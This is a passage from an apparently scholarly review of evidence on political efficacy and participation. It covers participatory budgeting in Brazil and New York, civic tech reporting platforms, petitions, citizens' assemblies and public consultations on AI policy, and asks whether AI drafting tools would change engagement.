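A rival explanation is that efficacy and participation go together because the same advantages produce both. Its best-known version is the resource model that Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady set out in *Voice and Equality* (1995). In their account, people stay out of politics because they can't take part, because they don't want to, or because nobody asked them. Those who can't are short of time, money or civic skills, such as writing a letter or running a meeting. People learn these skills at school and practice them at work, in churches and in voluntary organizations. A low sense of efficacy falls under the second reason, as does a lack of interest in politics.

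A manager who writes memos and chairs meetings all week will find it easy to write to the council, and she will probably tell a survey interviewer that she feels well qualified to participate. She also has money to donate and colleagues who ask her to join things. A survey would record high efficacy and high participation, but raising a night cleaner's confidence to the same level would not give the cleaner the manager's skills, money or contacts.

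The link between efficacy and participation shrinks but does not disappear when researchers compare people with similar resources and interest in politics. Oser and colleagues found that the link was not reliably weaker in studies that controlled for political interest. Controlling for political knowledge slightly weakened the link with online participation. Interest therefore seems unlikely to explain the remaining correlation, although the studies may have missed other advantages or measured them poorly.

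The resource model also supports the optimists' hope that drafting tools will help people like the cleaner, because these tools directly supply a civic skill. If she wrote more letters without feeling more qualified, surveys of efficacy would not detect the change.

Twin studies raise a more basic doubt about whether efficacy leads people to participate. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If one twin's efficacy predicts the other's turnout better in identical pairs, inherited differences probably contribute to both. *Sense of Control and Voting* found that inherited differences account for most of the link between turnout and efficacy, which it measured mainly as a general sense of control over one's life. *Revisiting the Link Between Political Trust and Political Participation* similarly reports that the same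 people are predisposed to be both trusting and politically active.

If efficacy caused people to vote, a twin whose experiences had given her more of it than her sister should also vote more. *Sense of Control and Voting* did not detect such a difference. This is evidence against a large causal effect, but it is weakened by survey error. Twin models treat careless or inconsistent answers as differences in the twins' experiences, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Heritability also reflects the circumstances in which people have lived so far, so it does not show that a new tool would leave efficacy or turnout unchanged.

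### Experiments that try to raise efficacy

The most direct test is to raise some people's sense of efficacy and see whether they participate more. This is hard because messages meant to raise efficacy often fail. Anspach and Draguljić (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, had more success in two online experiments in March 2020. One asked 685 people aged 18 to 30 about plastic waste, and the other asked 852 women about school supplies for disadvantaged children. Some participants read a message from an invented advocacy group about the achievements of one person, of young people or women as a group, or of the organization itself. The others read no message.

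Reading about one person's achievement raised belief in one's own ability to help by 0.8 points in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 12. In both experiments, people who scored higher on this scale said they were more willing to sign a petition, ask about volunteering or donate part of their pay. When the survey then gave everyone the chance to do these things, belief in one's own ability predicted only one act in one experiment, signing the petition on school supplies. Each additional point was associated with a 3.6-percentage-point higher chance of signing, so the increase from reading would account for about three more signatures per hundred readers. In the same experiment, belief in what women could achieve as a group was associated with more donations.

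Some messages may even have discouraged people. In the plastic waste experiment, readers of each of the three messages were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to ask about volunteering than non-readers with the same level of efficacy. Anspach and Draguljić have no settled explanation. One possibility is that a story about someone else solving the problem makes readers feel their own help is less necessary.

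The experiments are weaker evidence on causes than they appear because they randomized only who read a message, not who felt capable afterward. The people who felt capable and signed may have been those who sign most petitions anyway. Believing that one can reduce plastic waste is also different from believing that government will respond. Still, the gap between intentions and actions is a good reason to distrust any study of AI tools that only asks users whether they plan to take part more.

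### When people feel capable but ignored

In the evidence so far, people with more efficacy participate slightly more. The combination of high internal and low external efficacy fits this pattern less well. William Gamson argued in 1968 that people are easiest to mobilize when they distrust the authorities but feel able to influence them.

Someone who believes officials don't care may still act if she thinks a march, a lawsuit or a lost election would force them to respond. A person with low efficacy of both kinds has no such hope and is more likely to stay at home.

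The best-known evidence concerns Black Americans. Shingles in 1981, and Thomas Guterbock and Bruce London in 1983, found very high participation among those who combined low trust in government with high confidence in their own political abilities. One explanation was that a shared sense of unfair treatment had created a norm of political action within the community. Later scholars criticized this research's methods, and the pattern may not hold everywhere. *Reconciling Theories and Patterns in Black-White Voter Turnout Through a Mini Meta-Analysis*, which used surveys from 2016 and 2020, found that efficacy still relates to turnout differently for Black and white voters, so a single average for the whole population can be misleading.

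Distrust does not reliably produce protest. Across published studies, the average correlation between political trust and informal participation such as protest is 0.01. Distrust may mobilize people who feel capable and discourage those who don't, with the two effects canceling out, or it may make no difference to either group. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to report results separately for people with high and low internal efficacy.

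Low external efficacy is thus a poor measure of disengagement. The ANES index of external efficacy had been falling for decades when turnout in the 2020 presidential election reached a modern record. Some citizens whose AI-drafted letters go unanswered would probably give up, as the pessimists expect. But if the tools also make people feel more capable, others might conclude that letters are useless and turn to protest instead.

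## Evaluations of participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on uses for part of a public budget. Researchers can compare what residents chose with what the government paid for, and check whether participants felt or behaved differently afterward. Most surveys of efficacy, by contrast, record what people believe and do but not how officials responded.

### One year of participatory budgeting

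The best-known program began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.2 million people in southern Brazil, under a mayor from the left-wing Workers' Party. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) describes the yearly cycle that many Brazilian cities adapted from it. It starts with neighborhood assemblies open to every resident. Officials report on earlier projects, and residents list the investments they want and elect delegates. Delegates from all the neighborhoods then meet to rank the priorities.

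A smaller council of elected residents uses this ranking to draw up an investment plan with the mayor's staff. They give extra weight to projects that would serve many people, and to areas that are poor or badly short of the service. They also consider whether each project is technically and financially feasible. The city legislature votes on the resulting budget, and the residents' representatives then monitor construction and report delays to the mayor. Because the budget only authorizes spending, a mayor can still leave an approved project unbuilt.

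In New York City, each city council member decides whether to run participatory budgeting in their district. Residents suggest ideas, volunteers develop them into proposals, city agencies check cost and feasibility, and residents vote. Council members typically set a limit of $1 million per district, according to *Does participatory budgeting alter public spending*, part of a debate published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb). Another contribution to the debate reports that the number of participating districts grew from four of 51 in the 2013 fiscal year to 31 within six years.

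Participatory budgeting programs vary widely in how much money residents control. *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions* (Touchton and Wampler, 2014) reports that Brazilian programs have covered from 10% to 100% of a city's new capital spending, and in some cities 15% or more of the whole budget. If all 31 New York districts each put $1 million to a vote, residents decided about $31 million, or about 0.03% of the roughly $90 billion the city was then spending each year.

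### Spending and infant deaths in Brazil

Residents at the Porto Alegre assemblies ranked basic sanitation, such as sewers and drainage, as their top priority in 1992 and 1993. Other Brazilian cities reported similar priorities. If the assemblies influenced spending, cities that adopted participatory budgeting should have moved money toward sanitation.

Gonçalves tested this with data on 3,650 areas of Brazil from 1990 to 2004, of which 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. The method resembles difference-in-differences and controls for the mayor's party and trends within each state. Places that adopted the process were already richer, more urban and better educated, so Gonçalves repeated the comparison with narrower groups.

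| Comparison | Change in share of budget spent on health and sanitation | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | +3.3 percentage points | −2 |
| Adopters and non-adopters with similar incomes | +2.0 points | −1 |
| Adopters only, using differences in when they adopted | +1.2 points | −1 |

The shift in spending shrinks by almost two-thirds from the first row to the last, which suggests that much of the initial difference came from the kind of place that adopts participatory budgeting. But even 1.2 points is sizable, because adopters had been spending only about 11% of their budgets on health and sanitation. Total spending per person did not rise, so the money came from other categories, mainly housing and urban works. The evidence on infant deaths is weaker, because estimates as large as those in the last two rows would occur by chance alone more than one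 time in twenty.

Data on sewer connections offer some support for the idea that the new spending saved lives. Between 1991 and 2000, places without participatory budgeting partly caught up with adopters on most measures of living standards, but they fell further behind in the share of homes connected to a public sewer.

Touchton and Wampler studied the 253 Brazilian cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008. They estimated how likely each city was to adopt participatory budgeting, given its size, wealth, politics and region, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adoption was associated with 6% more spending on health and sanitation and 11% lower infant mortality. Cities that had used the process for at least eight years spent 23% more than non-adopters, while cities in their first four years spent no more.

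The larger effect in older programs may mean that participatory budgeting takes years to work, or it may reflect which programs survive. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil* found that cities were more likely to keep the process if they had political continuity, larger budgets per resident and more money for investment. A city with those advantages for eight years might have reduced infant deaths even without participatory budgeting. Touchton and Wampler controlled for the size of the budget, but not for investment or political continuity.

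Larsen reports in *Participatory budgeting no ‘magic bullet,’ study finds* that an earlier study by Wampler and Carew Boulding, using data from 1991 to 2000, found no significant change in overall well-being. Both explanations fit that result too, because few programs had been running for long by 2000.

A mayor's own commitment is hard to rule out as an explanation for the change in spending. In Brazil, the mayor alone decides whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and a mayor who wants to hear from poor neighborhoods may also want to build sewers there. Controlling for the mayor's party removes only part of this difference between mayors. The studies still provide reasonable evidence that residents had real influence where large sums were at stake, because spending moved toward what the assemblies had asked for. They did not measure whether residents felt more influential.

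### What New York's smaller sums changed

Votes on how to spend $1 million can still decide which projects go ahead. *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools* compared schools using the outcomes of New York's votes and found that winning raised the capital money a school received from its council member.

Participatory budgeting may also have changed broader spending priorities. Public Agenda's *Shifting Priorities* compared council members' spending before and after they adopted it, and found that they later devoted larger shares of their discretionary money to schools, street and traffic improvements, and public housing. Shybalkina and Bifulco (2019), in *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding*, used difference-in-differences, with districts that adopted the process later as the control group. They found that funding rose more in the second-poorest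 group of neighborhoods in the adopting districts than in the control group.

However, the money comes from each council member's own allocation, so none of it moves from rich districts to poor ones. The low limit also favors small projects. *Towards a “PB+”* (Su, 2026), which urges New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to expand participatory budgeting, reports that residents repeatedly complain it trained them to "think small".

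Su argues that the larger effects came from campaigns that grew out of the votes. So many residents became indignant about the state of elementary school bathrooms that the education department raised its budget for them from $70 million to $140 million in 2014–2015. One Brooklyn district's ballot included $250,000 toward a $15 million project to make a subway station accessible, openly labeled as a down payment to put pressure on the transit authority, which then paid the rest. These sums are much larger than the ones on the ballot, but they are weaker evidence of influence than the school study because there is no comparison to show what the agencies would have done otherwise.

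### Whether participants vote more in ordinary elections

Johnson, Carlson and Reynolds (2023), in *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, linked participants in New York's process to the state's voter records, which show whether a person voted, so the study did not have to rely on self-reports. They used coarsened exact matching to compare participants with voters from districts without participatory budgeting. This technique sorts people into broad categories, such as age bands, and compares only those who share the same combination of categories.

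Taking part raised a person's chance of voting in later elections by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The effect was larger among groups that tend to vote less, including young people, Black voters, and people with lower incomes or less education. Signal Cleveland's *Issue 38 debaters used the same study to prove points* reports that in local elections the increase was 15 points for white voters and 22 for Black voters. Turnout in those elections is usually lower, so it has more room to rise. The study covered only registered voters, but according to Su, almost a quarter of New York's participants have said they are not eligible to vote in regular elections.

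Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. Someone who spends an evening voting on playground repairs may have just become interested in local affairs, in which case they would have voted more in elections anyway. Participants may also vote more because an organizer can now call them, without feeling any more influential.

*Engaging Democracy* (Johnson, 2017), an earlier dissertation by one of the same researchers, provides a rough check by comparing overall turnout in 24 New York districts over seven election years. In its preferred model, adopting participatory budgeting would raise turnout in a typical district from 30% to 31.3% of registered voters. But the estimate depended heavily on the choice of model, and one version that ignored differences between election years gave a large negative effect. The effect also became indistinguishable from zero when Johnson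 added districts and cities from California, London and Edinburgh.

Fewer than 4% of a district's registered voters usually took part. If each of them became 8.4 points more likely to vote, turnout would rise by only about a third of a point. Most of a 1.3-point rise would therefore have to come from people who did not take part, perhaps because neighbors talked to them, or from other political organizing in the same districts. In Prague, turnout in local elections rose by 3 points in districts that introduced participatory budgeting compared with those that did not, according to *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation*. Participants alone could not plausibly explain that rise either, unless far more people took part than in New York.

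### Efficacy, taking part and real money

Participatory budgeting combines discussion and voting with real money, so a rise in efficacy could come from taking part or from the spending that results. People might feel more capable because they have argued a case in front of their neighbors, or feel heard because the city built what they chose.

For *Democratizing School Reform*, Collins (2026) recruited two New England middle schools with mostly Black and Latino students and promised each $10,000 a year. A random draw determined which school's students would decide how to spend the money; at the other school, the principal decided alone. The students debated in assemblies, ranked the options in a vote, and sent 75 classmates to a course where they turned the top choices into a shopping list.

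After a first year disrupted by COVID-19, the students who made the decisions showed a gain in internal efficacy, but it had faded by the end of the school year. The results were even weaker a year later, when, in Collins's account, the institutions involved followed through less well. The money itself cannot explain the initial gain, since both schools received the same sum. But with only two schools, another event at one of them, such as the arrival of a popular teacher, could explain it. The pattern suggests that taking part can briefly make people feel capable, and that institutions need to respond for the feeling to last.

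Evidence from another school is more favorable but much less informative. *Does school participatory budgeting increase students' political efficacy* found a large effect among 28 students at an Arizona middle school, but the students themselves judged how much their efficacy had grown, which invites a favorable answer from anyone who enjoyed the process.

European results are mixed. In *Citizen participation and its impact on political efficacy*, Rees, Walter and Rees found that external efficacy rose among active participants in German town hall meetings, which did not involve voting on a budget. People can therefore feel heard, at least for a while, without deciding how real money is spent. Participants in four Dutch budgeting programs, surveyed before and after taking part, showed no overall change in populist attitudes, which include the belief that politicians ignore ordinary people.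 The effect differed between participants with strongly populist views and the rest, so the average may hide changes within each group.

Randomly assigning whole communities would give stronger evidence, and researchers have done this in Chengdu, a Chinese city of more than 20 million people. They randomly chose which communities would deliberate and vote on the use of local resources (HKUST *Public Policy Bulletin*, 2025). They measured residents' attitudes and civic behavior six months after the process began. HKUST, a Hong Kong university, sees opportunities and risks in the findings and warns that a poorly designed process can be merely symbolic. The communities that voted also deliberated, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of control over money.

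A city could separate the effect of taking part from the effect of having influence by running the same meetings everywhere but making the vote binding only in randomly chosen neighborhoods. If residents' sense of efficacy rose equally in both groups, taking part would be enough to produce it. If it rose only where the vote was binding, residents would be responding to their actual influence.

### People who stay away

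Governments often adopt participatory budgeting to restore trust among the wider public, most of whom never attend. Jelle Turkenburg, a political scientist at the University of Twente, notes in *Assessing the impact of Dutch participatory budgeting processes on the political attitudes* that researchers have rarely established any effect on people who did not take part. Turkenburg's research in Amsterdam, Enschede and Drenthe, summarized in the University of Twente's *Citizen participation does not resolve political mistrust*, found that participatory budgeting and citizens' assemblies did not reach the distrustful people they were supposed to win back. They worked best when residents understood the process and what happened to the results.

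Telling people about a program is a weak substitute for taking part in it. *Does Citizen Participation in Budget Allocation Pay* (2022) reports a survey experiment in Buenos Aires in which some respondents received detailed information about who had taken part in the city's participatory budget and what it had produced. The information changed their trust and their view of the government's performance only marginally, though the effects were larger among people who started with a worse opinion of the local government.

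Turnout is less unequal in some participatory budgeting programs than in many other forms of participation. In a 2002 survey, people at Porto Alegre's assemblies had lower incomes than the average resident and were more likely to be women. However, the councilors who negotiated with the mayor's staff, and who had the most direct influence over the final plan, typically had above-average incomes or education.

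### When the money or the follow-through runs out

Attendance in Porto Alegre suggests that more residents take part when they see results. Fewer than 1,000 people took part in each of the first two years. Once the city began to build what they had asked for, participation jumped to 8,000 in 1992 and grew to more than 20,000 a year by the late 1990s. In the cost-benefit account, finished sewers gave residents a reason to raise their estimate of p, the chance that taking part would get them what they wanted. The Workers' Party's organizing may also have helped, since participants identified with the party more than other residents did.

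The same reasoning predicts that people will stop participating when projects stall, and many programs have given them reason to. Brazilian cities with less room in their budgets were more likely to abandon participatory budgeting. Porto Alegre suspended the process in 2017, according to *The credibility crisis and democratic governance*. In 2018, New York City voters approved a charter change that created a citywide process under the mayor. Su reports that Mayor Eric Adams then chose not to make it a priority, that some city agencies resisted carrying out funded projects, and that some used the process to make up for budget cuts. Residents gain very little by voting for a repair that the city would otherwise have paid for from its regular budget.

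Su calls processes that offer only small projects demoralizing, but also says that neither of New York's programs has been adequately evaluated, so this is an informed observer's judgment. Researchers could test it by following voters whose winning projects the city built and those whose winning projects it never built. If external efficacy and later participation fell further in the second group, broken promises would be the cause. If they fell equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be fatigue or the small sums involved.

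A legal requirement can keep a program running when the mayor changes. Peru requires local governments to decide part of their infrastructure budgets through participatory budgeting, and more than 1,900 cities and towns do so every year. The National Civic League's *The Quiet Power of Participatory Democracy* reports that about 8% of Peruvian adults attend the meetings even after 20 years. That is a small minority, but it shows that participation can last when people know there will be another round.

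### Where AI and other software could make a difference

Digital tools can bring in more voters without changing what wins. Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon, in *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment*, studied a statewide budgeting vote in Brazil, the largest in the world. They randomly chose which of 43,384 citizens would receive e-mails and text messages encouraging them to vote. The messages raised online voting by 4.7 percentage points but did not change which investments people supported, so the additional voters took part in a real decision whose result would probably have been the same without them.

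The method of counting votes can change how many residents get something they voted for. Many cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so a large group with similar tastes can win almost everything. The Method of Equal Shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters' shares can cover the cost. If 1,000 people voted on 50,000 Swiss francs, each would control 50 francs, and 100 supporters with unspent shares could fund a project costing 5,000. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* applied both methods to the same ballots in the town of Aarau. For almost the same spending, the usual method funded 7 projects and represented 41% of voters, while Equal Shares funded 17 cheaper ones and represented 58%.

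AI tools are more likely to help at the proposal stage. Researchers in Italy have tried using AI to help residents write proposals. This could bring in people who have a good idea but cannot describe it in a way that a city engineer would accept. But it does not increase the money available. If a district can afford five projects and receives 100 proposals, the average proposal has a 5% chance. With 1,000 proposals, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the agencies that check feasibility have ten times as much to read. Most of the new participants would then see their proposals lose.

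A city could still gain from better proposals, especially if they came from neighborhoods that had rarely submitted any. To test this, it could offer AI help in randomly chosen neighborhoods and count the projects proposed by first-time participants that it later built there.

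## Evaluations of civic tech, petitions and public consultations

Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on how to spend public money, but most other channels only let them make requests. Someone reports a pothole, signs a petition or comments on a draft policy, and officials decide whether to act. Many of these channels now run on civic tech, meaning digital tools for reporting problems to public bodies, contacting or petitioning them, or deliberating. The software often records both the request and the response, so researchers can follow what people do next, whether or not officials acted.

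### Whether people come back after officials respond

FixMyStreet is a British website where people report potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems by clicking on a map, and the site forwards each report to the local council. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analyzed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people made between 2007 and 2013. They examined whether people reported again after seeing their first problem fixed.

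In the raw data, 24.1% of people with a fixed problem reported again, compared with 13.6% of the rest. But users themselves marked most of the repairs, and someone who returns to the site to update a report is already keener than average. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore left out people who had marked their own problem as fixed, and relied on updates from councils and other users. They counted only repairs recorded within 35 days of the first report, and only new reports made after that period, so that the repair always came first. They also took account of the council, the date and whether the user had attached a photo, a rough sign of commitment.

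On this stricter comparison, an estimated 18.2% of people would report again after a repair and 11.6% without one, a 57% increase. The cost-benefit account predicts this increase if a mended road makes people expect their next report to succeed. Even so, more than four in five people whose problem was fixed did not report again within a year. A repair had only a small effect on how many reports a person went on to make, and attaching a photo to the first report was a better predictor of that number.

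Sjoberg and colleagues describe a repair as a sign of "objective efficacy", the actual ability to make a difference. A repair is only approximate evidence of influence, because the council might have mended the road anyway. They could not check whether repairs had really happened, and they acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause and effect. For example, councils may respond faster to people who write clear reports, and those people may be more likely to report again regardless of the response.

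An experiment in Kampala, Uganda, avoids this last problem because it randomized which neighborhoods got a response. Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, worked with the city government to recruit residents to answer text-message questions about local garbage collection. In some neighborhoods, the city turned the answers into weekly cleanup plans, and residents received texts and a phone call telling them that the city was using their reports. In the others, residents got no reply, and the city didn't see their reports until the eight-week period ended.

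Among people who had joined a round the previous year, 17.5% sent at least one usable report when the city did not respond, and about 27% did when it responded. Among new recruits, the share rose only from 34% to 39%. Buntaine and colleagues had expected this difference, reasoning that people start with some idea of how the city will behave and change it only as they gain experience. Across both groups, the city's response produced about one extra usable report for every three people over the eight weeks. It also produced more messages that staff had to clean up or throw away.

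Five weeks later, people in the neighborhoods that got a response did not trust the government more and were no more willing to volunteer to test another reporting service. They seem to have learned that they could get a response from this service, but not that government in general listens. Buntaine and colleagues did not measure external efficacy in that survey, so it may have risen. But the result gives little reason to expect one responsive channel to change how people see the rest of government.

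### A texting service that failed nationally

In 2011, researchers surveyed people in every parliamentary constituency in Uganda and ended each interview by inviting the respondent to text their member of parliament (MP). About 5% did. *I wld like u WMP to extend electricity 2 our village* (Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz, 2014) found that women, poor people and people in remote places made up a larger share of those who texted than of those who used existing channels, such as traveling to see an MP. Making the messages free increased their number by more than 40%, but it did not help these groups more than others.

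Uganda's parliament then launched a national texting service called uSpeak. A public lottery decided which of 186 volunteering MPs would take part first, and local radio stations advertised the service twice a day for six months in areas with about 10 million voters. The MPs received 1,946 messages in that time (Grossman, Humphreys and Sacramone-Lutz, 2020, *Information Technology and Political Engagement*), or about one a month for every 30,000 voters. The senders were richer, better educated and more often male than those in the pilot, and making messages free had no detectable effect. Parliament eventually phased the service out.

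Part of the explanation is that MPs rarely answered. Only 9% of the users the researchers phoned had ever heard back, and in 44 constituencies nobody had. According to login records, most MPs read few or none of their messages. In a later survey, almost half of respondents in areas with uSpeak said they would not text their MP because they did not expect a response, and about a quarter feared repercussions. Grossman and colleagues conclude that staying silent was rational.

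The radio campaign also worked badly. Fewer than one in 200 people in the participating areas said they knew the number to text. Even among people who had heard of the service, only about 0.2% used it, compared with 5% in the pilot. In the pilot, an interviewer sat with each person and invited them to write, which radio could not do. In a separate experiment in one district, three texts inviting people to take part in a phone poll raised the response rate from 9.4% to about 11.5%. Such invitations therefore help, but the gain is much smaller than the gap between the pilot and the national service.

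The researchers asked 2,714 people whether citizens like them could influence their MP. Agreement was higher where the MP had joined uSpeak, but the difference could be due to chance. People in those places also felt more able to influence some leaders who weren't involved in the service, so uSpeak probably doesn't explain the difference. An AI drafting tool that did well in a trial where staff invited every user in person and made sure someone answered could still fail in the same way.

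### How often digital platforms lead to action

In *When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?*, Peixoto and Fox (2016) compared 23 platforms, nearly all in developing countries, that collect complaints, opinions or votes about public services. They rated the response as high if the authorities acted on at least half of what citizens sent, medium if they acted on 20% to 50%, and low if they acted on less. Where these percentages were unavailable, they judged how far the platform had met its own goals. Seven platforms got a high response, four a medium one, and twelve a low one or none.

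| Platform | What citizens sent | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Rio 1746, Brazil | Complaints about city services | 99% solved |
| I Change My City, India | Complaints about local problems | 51% resolved |
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | Reports about the water supply | Action on 40% |
| Check My School, Philippines | Reports of school problems | 11% answered |
| LAPOR, Indonesia | Complaints about anything from absent teachers to damaged roads | 8% answered |
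| MyVoice, Nigeria | Messages about public services | 6 of 314 answered |
| Huduma, Kenya | Reports by text, e-mail and Twitter | None of 3,000 resolved |

The figures at the top of the table may be unreliable because several come from the platforms' own websites. Peixoto and Fox also left out platforms with too little evidence to judge. If platforms that get no response also keep poor records, responses are rarer overall than the table suggests.

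U-Report, which UNICEF runs in Uganda, sends weekly poll questions by text message and gives the results to MPs and the news media. More than 299,000 people had signed up, but an evaluation found no systematic evidence that the polls had affected policy or what MPs did. The participants were also an unusual group, since 47% had some university education and a quarter worked for the government.

In all seven cases with a high response, the government either ran the platform or was a partner in it. Other platforms had government partners and still got little response, so a partnership may help but is not enough. Peixoto and Fox conclude that most platforms have increased officials' ability to respond but not yet their willingness. For example, Kenya's MajiVoice, which handles complaints about water companies, makes it easier to respond by attaching each complaint to a work order that managers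 can track, and a regulator monitors the results. Three-quarters of its complaints were made in person and fewer than 3% arrived by text or online, so its success owes more to tracking complaints than to making them easier to send. An AI tool that sorts complaints would probably have the same limits. It could help a water company find the worst leaks, but customers would benefit little unless the company wanted to mend them.

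Officials can also act on individual complaints without improving the service as a whole. *Individualized text messages about public services fail to sway voters*, a study of Ugandan elections, notes that available evidence does not show that citizens' reports by phone meaningfully change public services. The Kampala residents who kept reporting garbage may have gotten some of it cleaned up without getting a better collection system.

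### Official petitions

Official e-petition systems promise a response once a petition has enough signatures. In the United Kingdom, the government replies to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate, as the chair of the Petitions Committee explains in PoliticsHome. In *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing*, Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts (2017) tracked some 20,000 petitions on an earlier version of the UK site. More than 99% fell short of 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1% reached 100,000.

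Petitions that reach the signature threshold get a government reply, but it is often a refusal. In April 2026, for example, the government answered the petition "Stop the Chagos Deal" on the UK Government and Parliament *Petitions* site by saying the deal was vital to the country's defense. The number of replies is therefore a poor measure of petitioners' influence.

The effect of even the largest petitions is hard to judge, because no one can observe what a government would have done without them. UK Government and Parliament (2025) recorded 2,984,191 signatures on a petition against digital identity cards. The government answered in October 2025 that it would introduce a digital ID anyway, and MPs debated the petition that December. In January 2026, ministers dropped their plan to make the ID compulsory for proving the right to work. The petition may have contributed to this, but the plan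 had also met opposition in Parliament and lost support in opinion polls.

Researchers at the University of Lincoln argue that legislatures should pay attention to how they treat petitioners, because the vast majority will not get what they ask for. A survey of people who had petitioned the Scottish Parliament supports this. Carman (2010), in *The Process is the Reality*, found that their trust in the political system depended far more on how they thought the Parliament had handled their petition than on the outcome. Carman warns that new ways to take part will not raise public support unless the people who use them see the procedures as fair and politically neutral.

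People who already trust the Parliament may also be more likely to think it treated them fairly. If fair treatment does build trust, petitioners who get a proper hearing and lose to a better argument may still trust the Parliament, which is a good outcome. But a parliament could also keep petitioners content with courteous, AI-drafted replies while never changing a decision, and researchers could not distinguish the two cases by surveying trust.

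Handling petitions fairly also takes time. Petitions to the Scottish Parliament stayed open for an average of 268 days between 1999 and 2006. Murray Blackburn Mackenzie's *From Freddos to Frank's Law* (2026) cautiously suggests that they now stay open longer, even though there are fewer of them. People can submit a petition from anywhere in the world, and there are no data on how much time the Parliament spends on petitioners outside Scotland. The system is already slow and would have trouble handling a large increase in AI-written petitions.

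### Citizens' assemblies and ignored advice

A citizens' assembly brings together a small group of people, usually chosen by lot, to study an issue, hear from experts and make recommendations. Researchers also call it a mini-public. Almost nobody takes part in one, so an assembly can raise a whole population's sense of political efficacy only if just hearing about it has that effect.

There is some evidence from Oregon that citizens' panels can raise other voters' sense of political efficacy. Before some statewide votes on ballot measures, about twenty voters spend several days examining a measure, and the state prints their one-page statement in the pamphlet it mails to voters. *Emanating Effects* (Katherine Knobloch, Michael Barthel and John Gastil, 2020) linked awareness of this process and use of the statement to gains in voters' sense of political efficacy. People who read a voters'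 pamphlet closely may differ from those who don't in ways that a survey misses, so the statement may not have caused the whole gain. Oregon's panel also has the unusual advantage of advising voters, who make the decision themselves, so no government can shelve its work.

Most assemblies advise politicians, who can ignore them. *Scaling Up* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) used an experiment with 1,309 people to test how the wider public reacts to such mini-publics. Involving a mini-public made decisions seem more legitimate, but largely when its recommendations were honored. It made no difference whether elected representatives or voters in a referendum overturned them. The gain came from people with low political trust, whom Turkenburg found Dutch participation programs had failed to reach. Distrustful people may therefore credit a government for following other citizens' advice even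 if they stay away from meetings themselves.

Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere's *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023) reports an experiment with 3,102 Belgians. Political support was higher when the government adopted all of a mini-public's recommendations than when politicians made the decision in the usual way. When the government adopted none of the recommendations, support was lower than under the usual process.

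The two experiments differ on whether ignoring an assembly does harm or only loses the benefit of holding it, perhaps because they measured somewhat different attitudes. Both surveyed only immediate reactions, so neither can show whether people would later stop taking part. But both found that the public cares what happens to the recommendations, which is evidence against the idea that being consulted is enough.

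Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, argue that participatory processes should be compared with decisions that representatives make alone. In twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, people saw the participatory processes as fairer. Those whose side loses generally rate any decision as less fair than the winners do, so their disappointment doesn't prove that participation fails. They can be unhappy with a decision and still consider it fairer than if representatives had made it alone.

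People who take part in real processes report both pleasure and disappointment. Carnegie UK's *Engaging Democracy Programme Insight Summary 2* (2024) reports that many participants in deliberative and participatory projects in Britain felt positive. It also warns that participants may lose trust in the organizers if nobody explains at the start how the results will be used.

José Luis Fernández-Martínez, Patricia García-Espín and Manuel Jiménez-Sánchez (2020) call the disappointment "participatory frustration". In a qualitative study of local participation in Spain, they describe it as an unintended effect of programs meant to bring citizens closer to government. People arrive with high expectations, partly because officials have encouraged them, and become disillusioned when the process delivers less. This resembles what happened to Arnstein's residents when their service center opened.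 The study does not show how common this frustration is, and people with strong grievances may be more willing to talk about them.

### Three consultations on AI policy

Public consultations are open to far more people than an assembly, but participants often find it harder to see what became of their views. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined how Australia, the United States and Colombia asked for comments on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. They chose these countries partly because their governments published the comments, although Australia kept some confidential.

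| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time open for comments | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Share from individuals | 36% of those published | 74% | 1% (most respondents were academics) |
| What the government published afterward | A response linking some comments to planned measures | A report that mentioned the consultation | A final plan with the same structure as the draft |

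None of the governments did much to reach people who don't already follow policy. The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry did not attach its draft plan to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final plan six days after comments closed. Australia did the most, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables.

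Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments really changed its policy because of the comments. The evidence is strongest in Colombia, where six days left little time to rethink anything. The ministry told them by e-mail that its staff had analyzed the comments carefully and used them to refine the plan, but the published document did not identify any resulting changes.

The verdict seems too harsh on Australia. Its government set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safety rules, and said it did so in response to submissions asking for specialized oversight. If ministers would not otherwise have created the group, those submissions had real influence. But ministers may have wanted such a group from the start and quoted the comments that agreed with them.

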